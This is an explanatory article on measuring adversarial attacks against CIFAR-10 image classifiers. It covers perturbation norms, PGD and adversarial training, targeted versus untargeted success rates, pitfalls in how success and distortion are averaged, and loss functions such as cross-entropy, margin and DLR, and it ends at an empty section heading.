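# Measuring attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models: success rates, perturbation size, and targeted versus untargeted attacks

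## What is tested and how success is counted

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A neural network that labels a photograph "cat" may label it "dog" after a change too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked versions of its training images, makes such changes harder to find but does not rule them out, so researchers test the trained model by attacking it. They report either the share of images on which the attack worked or the size of the change it needed. Both numbers depend on whether the attacker accepts any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or wants a specific one (a targeted attack).

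Much of this testing happens on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs.

### The images and the classifier

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Papers usually divide these by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1.

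A classifier takes in an image's 3,072 numbers and outputs ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 4.1, the logit for "dog" is 3.8 and the other eight are below 1. The model predicts "cat", but an attack only has to raise the "dog" logit by a little over 0.3 relative to the "cat" logit to change the prediction to "dog".

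### The size of a change

An attacker with no limit could simply paste a dog over the cat. Even a generous limit can make the test pointless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that anyone who may move every value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into uniform grey, which would fool any classifier. A test therefore fixes a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the change. If δ stands for the list of 3,072 changes on the 0-to-1 scale, four norms are in common use:

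| Norm | Formula | What it measures | One value moved by 8/255 | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | max \|δᵢ\| | largest single change | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | √(Σ δᵢ²) | Euclidean length | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ℓ1 | Σ \|δᵢ\| | summed size | 0.031 | 96.4 |
| ℓ0 | count of δᵢ ≠ 0 | number of changed values | 1 | 3,072 |

The choice of norm affects the perturbations an attack produces. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack programs, reports that perturbations are sparse under ℓ0 and become increasingly dense through ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves its value the same.

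The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 3% of the 0–255 scale. If a pixel has red 120, green 60 and blue 250, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 52 to 68, and blue from 242 to 255, where the scale ends. The same limit applies independently to each of the other 1,023 pixels, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated in the rules of *cifar10 challenge*, a public contest to break their model. Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Because 0.031 is about 7.9/255, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, flags the entries that use it.

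The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, enough to change one value by half the scale or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length more than three times as large, so a result at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and a result at 0.5 in ℓ2 measure different things. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that no allowed change should alter the true label.

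A perturbation budget also doesn't determine how the change is spread across the image. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used an ℓ1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, which allows an attack to change four values across their full range or about 127 values by 8/255 each. They reran three ℓ1 attacks while also capping the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their original success. Results varied more for adversarially trained models.

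### Adversarial training and PGD

Researchers had added attacked images to training data before 2017. The form of adversarial training that later work takes as its reference point comes from Mądry and colleagues, who wrote it as a min-max problem. For n training images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_k+\delta,\, y_k)$$

Here xₖ is the k-th image, yₖ is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes, which for CIFAR-10 means every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses.

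If the worst loss for an image were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the model there, whatever the method of attack. Unfortunately, exact methods for finding the inner maximum do not scale to networks of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so in effect the method climbs.) It runs as follows:

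1. **Random start.** Shift each of the 3,072 values by a random amount within the budget.
2. **Gradient.** Work out, for each value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
3. **Signed step.** Ignore the steepness and keep only the sign. Move each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. **Projection.** Where a value has left the allowed range around its original, or the 0–255 scale, put it back at the nearest limit. Return to the gradient and repeat.

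In symbols, with Π for the projection and t for the step number:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For example, suppose a value starts at 120, the budget is 8, and each step is 2. If the random start moves the value to 125 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value goes to 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient's sign changes. Using only the sign suits the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change, so changing every value by the same amount uses no more of the budget than changing one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single signed step of full size ε without the random start.

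For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2 pixel levels each and a budget of 8. They attacked each batch of training images and updated the weights on the attacked versions instead of the originals. They attacked each image again from a new random start every time it came up in training, so the attacks were matched to the current model. At this budget, a network trained on FGSM images overfitted to that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

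Seven steps of PGD may not find the true maximum loss, but Mądry and colleagues offered indirect evidence that PGD comes close. For a handful of test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations than PGD does, though isolated ones might exist. The number of steps still mattered. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

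### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack on an image with correct label y succeeds when the model predicts any class other than y. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only when the logit for t is the highest of the ten. PGD becomes targeted by stepping downhill on the loss for t instead of uphill on the loss for y. The choice of t matters because some classes are harder to reach than others. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew t at random from the wrong classes for each image. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe that papers proposing attacks mostly report targeted results and papers proposing defences mostly report untargeted ones, since each side prefers the version that makes its own claim stronger.

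The attacker's access to the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients, which PGD requires. Black-box attacks work without those gradients. Dong and colleagues distinguish transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one, from attacks that query the real model and use either its output probabilities (score-based) or only its chosen label (decision-based).

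Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Under seven-step PGD with white-box access, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 50.0% accuracy. It kept 64.2% when the attacked images were generated on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when they were generated on a copy with ordinary training. The last test alone would make the network look almost fully robust. RobustBench assumes white-box access throughout.

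### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under every allowed change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for example, uses this definition. No attack can measure robust accuracy directly, because when PGD, say, fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or PGD may have missed one. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers count an image as robust if their attacks fail on it, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack gives a tighter bound. The bound can be far too high for a model with gradient masking, where gradients don't guide the search to adversarial examples that exist. RobustBench uses AutoAttack,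 a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's listed robust accuracy when another attack reduces it further.

Attack success rate looks like the same thing seen from the other side. Whether it is depends on the denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives

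robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show what this does:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust error (all images) | Success rate (initially correct images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% | 21.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 entry | 87.14% | 44.04% | 55.96% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

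The top model classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 images correctly before the attack and 7,371 after it. The attack therefore flips 1,997 images, or 21.3% of those the model first classified correctly. The robust error also includes the 632 images the model got wrong before the attack, for a total of 2,629, or 26.3% of all 10,000. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who compares one paper's 26% with another's 21% may mistake a difference in calculation for progress.

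*RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate rather than robust accuracy because clean accuracy differs between models, and robust accuracy mixes that difference with resistance to attack. The reasoning is sound, but dividing by the number of initially correct images means that each model is scored on a different set of images, which can make comparisons misleading. In RobustBench, a small five-layer network built so that its robustness can be proved has 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy, while a large network trained with 20 million extra synthetic images has 92.44% and 67.31%. The success rates on initially correct images are 27.0% and 27.2%, so the small network appears very slightly more robust, although it is right about half as often under attack. A success rate with this denominator should therefore be reported with the clean accuracy.

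Other papers divide by all images. Cinà and colleagues do this, and count an image the model already misclassifies as a success with a perturbation of size zero. Under this rule, robust accuracy is exactly one minus the success rate, and it equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all images. Dong and colleagues divide their untargeted rate by the initially correct images and their targeted rate by all images, even for the same model. The practice of counting only initially correct images continues in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which measures robust accuracy on CIFAR with untargeted twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

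The formula above holds because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If someone attacks the whole test set and compares accuracy before and after, the attack may accidentally correct some misclassified images, and each of these offsets one successful attack in the comparison. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a success rate estimated from accuracies was too low for this reason.

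All of these rates require a perturbation budget. Some attacks have no budget and estimate the minimum distortion by searching for the smallest change that causes an error. They can succeed on almost every image, so a 100% success rate carries no information about the model. For these attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends either reporting the distortion or stating a threshold and counting every larger change as a failure.

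## How targeted success, untargeted success and distortion are related

For each image, an attack without a perturbation budget returns a distance, while an attack with a budget returns whether it succeeded. Simple relations connect these two kinds of result, and also connect targeted and untargeted results. They hold for every classifier, however it was trained, because they depend only on the model giving each image exactly one label.

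### The nearest wrong class

Let dₜ(x) be the minimum distortion from an image x to a wrong class t, meaning the size of the smallest change after which the model predicts t. Let d(x) be the untargeted minimum distortion, the size of the smallest change after which the model predicts anything except the correct label y. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defines both as the shortest distance from x to a set of images. For a targeted attack, the set contains every image that the model labels t. For an untargeted attack, it contains every image that the model labels something other than y, which on CIFAR-10 means the sets for the nine wrong classes put together. The closest point of the combined set must lie in one of the nine, so

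$$d(x) = \min_{t\neq y} d_t(x)$$

An attack with budget ε can succeed on x exactly when the minimum distortion for its goal is at most ε. If Vₜ(ε) stands for the images that some allowed change moves into the wrong class t, and V(ε) for the images open to an untargeted attack, then

$$V(\varepsilon) = \bigcup_{t} V_t(\varepsilon)$$

An image is open to untargeted attack, in other words, if at least one wrong class is within reach.

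Suppose an attack always finds an adversarial example within the perturbation limit if one exists. It tries each image with all nine wrong classes as targets and succeeds on a share p of the image-target pairs. The untargeted success rate is then between p and 9p. It equals p if every vulnerable image can be misclassified as any of the nine classes, and 9p if each can be misclassified as only one. A targeted success rate of 10% over all pairs is therefore compatible with an untargeted rate anywhere from 10% to 90%.

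An attacker's goal can also fall between targeted and untargeted. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the same formulation covers an attacker who will accept any class from a chosen set. The minimum distortion is then the smallest dₜ among those classes, and adding classes can reduce it but never increase it.

### Best, average and worst case

Since dₜ differs from one target to another, a targeted result depends on who picked the target and how. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three cases:

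- **Average case:** pick the target at random from the wrong classes.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and report the one that was hardest to reach.

"Best" here means easiest for the attacker. If the search is perfect, the best-case distortion equals the untargeted minimum distortion, by the first formula above. The name can be confusing because other authors use "worst-case robustness" for a model's robustness against the strongest possible attacker, which is what Carlini and Wagner call the best case.

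An invented example shows how much targeted and untargeted success rates can differ. A model classifies images as cat, dog, deer or frog, and it correctly labels four photographs of cats. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distortion, in units of 1/255, that makes the model assign each photograph to each wrong class.

| Image | To dog | To deer | To frog | Easiest target | Average over targets | Hardest target |
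|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 9.33 | 14 |
| B | 7 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 9.67 | 12 |
| C | 11 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12.33 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 15.33 | 18 |
| Mean distortion | 9.5 | 10 | 15.5 | 7.75 | 11.67 | 16 |
| Success at budget 8 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 25% (of pairs) | 0% |

At the usual budget of 8, a perfect attack can make the model classify A and B as "dog" and C as "deer", but it can't make any image "frog". It therefore succeeds on three of the four images, for an untargeted success rate of 75%. Only three of the twelve image-target pairs succeed, which is 25%, and the rate on the hardest target is 0%. All three rates are for the same model, images, budget and attack. The untargeted rate is three times the rate over pairs because each vulnerable image can be misclassified as only one class. This is the largest ratio possible with three wrong classes.

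The easiest target has to be chosen separately for each image. "Dog" is the easiest single class on average, with a mean of 9.5, but the untargeted mean is 7.75 because C and D are closer to "deer". The hardest target also varies by image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report a worst case for the single hardest target class in a dataset, while Carlini and Wagner look for the hardest class for each image. In the example, "frog" is the hardest single class, with a mean of 15.5, but B is closer to "frog" than to "deer", so the mean for the hardest class per image is 16. At a budget of 10, the success rate is 25% for the single hardest class and 0% for the hardest class per image.

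Trying every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it would take 999, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets. A sample may miss both the easiest and the hardest class, which makes the best case look harder than it is and the worst case look easier. Drawing one target per image, as in the average case, takes only one run and gives the right answer on average, but it adds noise. With the four photographs above, a random draw has about a 30% chance of producing no successes (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔, since the attack never succeeds on D), but over 10,000 images the noise is negligible.

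An image that the model already misclassifies has an untargeted distortion of zero, but its targeted distortion is zero for only one of the nine wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network had 80% accuracy, and they attacked the first 1,000 test images, including any it misclassified. They note that a best-case attack on such a classifier needs no change for 20% of images. Their mean ℓ2 distortions were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51 for the best, average and worst case. If about 200 of the 1,000 best-case distortions were zero, the best-case mean over the remaining images was about 0.21.

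The relation between targeted and untargeted success rates also holds only if both denominators contain the same images. For each target class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count every image that neither belongs to that class nor is already classified as it. This includes images that the model misclassifies as some third class, which their untargeted rate excludes. One has to remove these images before combining the targeted rates into an untargeted one.

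### How much farther the other classes can be

The minimum relation says that a targeted attack never needs a smaller change than an untargeted one. It puts no ceiling on the difference. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derive a ceiling under further assumptions. They treat images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1, and use a fact about such cubes: in high dimensions, almost every point lies within a short ℓ2 distance of any region that fills a fixed share of the volume. If the classifier gives every class at least a share V₀ of the cube, then asking for a particular class adds no more than about

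$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

to the distance in the bound for untargeted attacks. With ten classes of equal volume, ε₀ is 0.86, however many pixels the images have. A given change to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length that grows with the square root of the number of values, so for large images the extra 0.86 becomes negligible by comparison.

The theorem is of little use for CIFAR-10. An extra distance of 0.86 already exceeds the leaderboard's whole ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The proof also assumes that the images of a class spread out over the cube, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images occupy a tiny part of it. Their estimate for photographs of food at CIFAR-10's resolution implies that the bound guarantees nothing until the ℓ2 distance reaches about 28, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. How much farther away the other classes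 are therefore has to be measured on each model. In experiments on larger images, the same group found that targeted attacks did need larger changes.

### From distortion to success rate and back

The success rate at any budget is the fraction of images whose minimum distortion is within that budget. For attacks that search for the smallest change, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends sorting the images by distance and moving a threshold along the list. This produces a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. For the four photographs under untargeted attack, the curve is at 100% for budgets below 5, then drops to 75% at 5, 50% at 6, 25% at 7 and zero at 13.

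A success rate at a fixed budget is one point on this curve. The median distortion is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the budget at which it succeeds on 90%, which depends more on the images that are hard to attack. The mean distortion is the area under the curve, which in the example is 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 = 7.75, the same as the mean of 5, 7, 6 and 13.

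The success rate at one budget does not determine the rate at other budgets. Suppose a second model has untargeted distortions of 1, 1, 1 and 40 on the same photographs. Its success rate at budget 8 is also 75%, but its mean distortion is 10.75, compared with 7.75 for the first model. Reporting only the mean would make the second model look more robust, even though a change of a single level is enough to make it misclassify three of the four images.

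### What an attack finds

The relations above hold for true minimum distortions but can fail for measured ones, because an attack finds only an upper bound on the minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines several attacks that search for the smallest change, states this for each distance an attack returns. Suppose an untargeted search on B stops at a change of size 9, while a search aimed at "dog" finds the change of size 7. B would then count as robust at a budget of 8 under the untargeted search, even though the targeted search found a change within that budget.

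Such reversals happen, partly because aiming at one class can make the search easier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls untargeted attacks strictly easier in theory but warns that targeting each wrong class in turn can give better results in practice. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Running all these targeted attacks, nine per image on CIFAR-10, is called a multi-target attack, and any error it produces counts as an untargeted success.

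The direction of the search and the rule for success are separate choices. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a chosen class only guides the search, so a run aimed at "frog" that ends at "dog" is still a valid untargeted result. Under a targeted rule, the same run is a failure. An untargeted search can also provide information about targeted distortion. If it ends at "dog" with a change of 7, the minimum distortion to "dog" is at most 7. Readers can't tell which success rule was used if a paper states only that it "ran a targeted attack".

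One can combine different attacks in the same way as different targets. If one attack breaks images A and B out of four and another breaks only C, their success rates are 50% and 25%, but together they break 75% of the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends using the most successful attack on each image instead of reporting the average for the best single attack.

### Averaging over successes

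Attacks that search for the smallest change sometimes find no adversarial example for an image, which leaves no distortion to report for it. Many papers therefore average distortion over the successes only, which can make a worse attack look better.

One untargeted attack on the four photographs might break only A, with a change of size 5, giving 25% success and a mean distortion of 5. Another might break A, B and C with changes of 5, 7 and 6, giving 75% success and a mean distortion of 6. Someone comparing only the means would prefer the first attack, even though it found a third as many adversarial examples. The second attack matched it on A, and its mean is higher only because it also succeeded on two harder images.

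Carlini and Wagner tested seven objective functions, the formulas that an attack tries to minimize, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. When an attack sometimes failed, they averaged the distortion over its successes only. One objective compares the probability of the target class with the highest probability among the other classes. Another makes the same comparison using logits.

| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
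|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1.94 (100% success) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

With logits, the mean ℓ2 distortion rises as the target gets harder, as it must for true minimum distortions. With probabilities it falls, because the attack fails on more images and those on which it still succeeds need smaller changes. The fall therefore does not show that the hardest class is the closest. The figures in the table come from one of three methods that Carlini and Wagner tried for keeping pixel values within the valid range. With the other two, the mean for the probability objective rose with difficulty while success still fell, so the bias from averaging only over successes does not always outweigh the other effects.

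Averaging distortion over only the successful attacks is harmless when every attack succeeds on every image. *PDPGD* (2021) averages this way, but all its attacks reached 100% success except one attack on one model, so the averages almost always cover the same images. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) averages over the initially correct images on which each attack succeeded, and that set can change from attack to attack. It also reports robust accuracy at five budgets for each model, which is a safer comparison. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) labels its average a "conditional average distortion", gives the success rate next to it, and includes a curve of success against distortion.

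Another remedy is to give failures a large distortion instead of dropping them. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), which attacks models that label every pixel of a scene, assigns each failure the full ℓ∞ range of 255 levels. In the four-photograph example, this changes the two means to 192.5 and 68.25. The better attack now has the lower mean, but both means depend mostly on the arbitrary 255. The median works better. It is 255 for the attack that breaks only A, which correctly shows that the attack failed on more than half the images. For the attack that breaks A, B and C, it is 6.5, the true median, even though the attack never broke D. However, the median would still be 6.5 if D's distortion were 130 instead of 13.

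*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports medians separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, and omits the line from its plots where an attack succeeded on less than half the images. Some recent work still takes medians over successes only. Shirian and colleagues do this when they describe the structure of perturbations, but they compute success rates over all initially correct images. When they compare two attacks, they match them image by image and state any further condition. Matching removes the bias for the images on which both attacks succeed, but the success rates must still be reported with the matched comparison, because in the example the two attacks tie on A.

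### Which kind of attack is stronger

Carlini and Wagner leave untargeted attacks out of their paper and call them "strictly less powerful than targeted attacks". Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker than non-targeted attacks". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, treats these claims as conflicting and tries to settle the matter by experiment.

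Carlini and Wagner's statement is about what a success gives the attacker. An attacker who can make the model give a cat image any chosen label can also make it misclassify the image, but one who can only cause a misclassification may not be able to choose the label. Kurakin and colleagues' statement is about how often an attack reaches its goal. They ran a contest in which attackers altered ImageNet-style photographs without access to the defending models, with ℓ∞ budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. An untargeted attack scored a point whenever a defence mislabelled an image, and a targeted attack only when the defence gave the assigned label. The same team won both tracks, with 78% of the possible points for its untargeted attack and 40% for its targeted one. The two statements are compatible because, by the minimum relation, a particular wrong class is never closer than the nearest one, so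 the targeted goal is harder, and reaching it gives the attacker more control.

Targeted attacks give the attacker more control over the output, but whether they do more damage depends on how the classifier is used. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker wants malicious programs to pass as benign and may not care about the opposite error. The targeted and untargeted goals coincide in this case because there are only two classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, and the nearest wrong class may be harmless. For example, an untargeted attack on a truck image might stop at "automobile", which would matter little to a system that only has to tell vehicles from animals.

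Lindqvist's experiment does not settle whether targeted attacks are weaker than untargeted ones. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% clean accuracy, an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack left 8.5% accuracy, and a version with random targets left 84.0%. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are weaker. But this attack has no perturbation budget, and Carlini and Wagner used it to reach the assigned class on all 1,000 of their CIFAR-10 images. A version that barely lowers accuracy has probably gone wrong, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats such a failure as a sign that the attack was used incorrectly. Lindqvist's PGD results at a budget of 8/255 are more believable. The untargeted attack left 10.9% accuracy and the targeted one left 44.9%. However, remaining accuracy does not measure targeted success, because an image aimed at "frog" but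 misclassified as "dog" also lowers accuracy.

Lindqvist also writes that Kurakin and colleagues found even "worst-case" targeted attacks to be weaker. But in the contest, an attack's worst score was its score against the defence that resisted it best, not its score on the hardest target class. Every targeted attack had a worst score of zero, which means that for each one, at least one defence never gave an assigned label.

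### Why attack papers and defence papers report different results

Attack papers tend to report targeted results and defence papers untargeted ones because of the same asymmetry, as Tramèr and colleagues explain in a footnote. A targeted result is stronger evidence that an attack works, because a successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. For a defence, the untargeted result is stronger evidence, since a model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one. Tramèr and colleagues used the untargeted goal to re-test published defences because future defence papers will usually choose it.

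Both implications concern which adversarial examples exist. If one untargeted attack fails against a model, another untargeted attack or a targeted one may still succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends that evaluators try both kinds and state which they used.

A defence paper that reports only targeted success can make a model look more robust than it is. In the four-photograph example, an untargeted attack breaks 75% of the images, but targeted attacks succeed on only 25% of image-target pairs, and on none when the hardest target is used. On CIFAR-10, if the success rate for random targets is 5%, the untargeted rate could be as high as 45%, even if the attack succeeded wherever success was possible. An attack paper that reports only untargeted success can overstate the attacker's control over the predicted class, because a rate of 75% is compatible with an attacker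 who can never reach the class they want.

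## Attacks at a fixed perturbation size

An attack at a fixed perturbation size succeeds if it changes the model's predicted label and fails otherwise. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips that label, so success or failure gives the search no gradient to follow. The attack therefore maximizes a loss, a smoothly varying number used as a proxy for success. Different losses miss different adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy depends partly on the loss the attacker chose.

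### Why a high loss can still mean failure

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, climbs on the cross-entropy loss. If zⱼ is the logit of class j, y is the correct class and p_y is its softmax probability, then

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

This loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the prediction depends on whether another class has a higher probability. If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model is right. If the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the correct class has less than a tenth, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability and the model is wrong. Between those values, the model can be right or wrong.

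Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example from this middle range in *SDM*, their paper proposing a new attack. They perturbed one image in two ways, both within 8/255. In both cases, the correct class is 4 and the strongest wrong class is 6.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 4 (correct) | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of class 6 | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
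| Prediction | 4 (attack failed) | 6 (attack succeeded) |

The first version has the higher cross-entropy loss, but only the second fools the model. In the first, the probability taken from class 4 is spread over the nine wrong classes, and none of them overtakes class 4. In the second, most of that probability goes to class 6, which does overtake it.

To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack, adapted to the same ℓ∞ limit, succeeded on 190 images where PGD had failed. PGD's failed versions of those images had an average cross-entropy loss 0.105 higher than the successful versions from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Across their tests, the problem affected 1.5% to 3% of images.

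Cross-entropy has another weakness, which can cause much larger errors. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace it to the gradient with respect to the image, which one can write as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pₖ is close to 0, so the sum is nearly zero. A computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction. A model can reach this state without being any harder to fool. In the earlier example, the logits were 4.1 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog". Multiplying all ten logits by 1,000 changes no predictions, so the same adversarial examples still fool the model. But the gap grows from 0.3 to 300, and the probability of "dog" falls to about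 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% under an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy, but only 40.2% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective, even though it changed none of the model's decisions.

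### Losses that compare logits

The logit objective that Carlini and Wagner found most effective leads to what later papers call the CW loss or margin loss:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the logits of classes 4 and 6 are 1.438 and 1.036 in the first version and 2.864 and 3.367 in the second. The margins are therefore −0.402 and 0.503, which puts the two versions in the right order.

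Multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies the margin by 1,000, so in principle an extreme scale could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference of logits. If z₍₁₎ is the highest logit, z₍₂₎ the second highest and so on, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\mathrm{Margin}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

DLR doesn't change if a constant is added to all the logits or if they are all multiplied by a positive constant. It is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when the model is wrong. For the two versions above, it is −0.358 and 0.135. The denominator also favours points where the two leading classes are close together and well ahead of the third, because a small further change can flip the prediction there.

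For a chosen class t, Croce and Hein use

$$\mathrm{Targeted\ DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the loss would then equal −1 as long as that ranking held, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. The best ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin loss and 50.5% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR have similar averages, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

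Neither the margin loss nor DLR fully replaces cross-entropy. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss or with DLR at different stages of a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 and 1.39 points on average.

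### Aiming at every wrong class in turn

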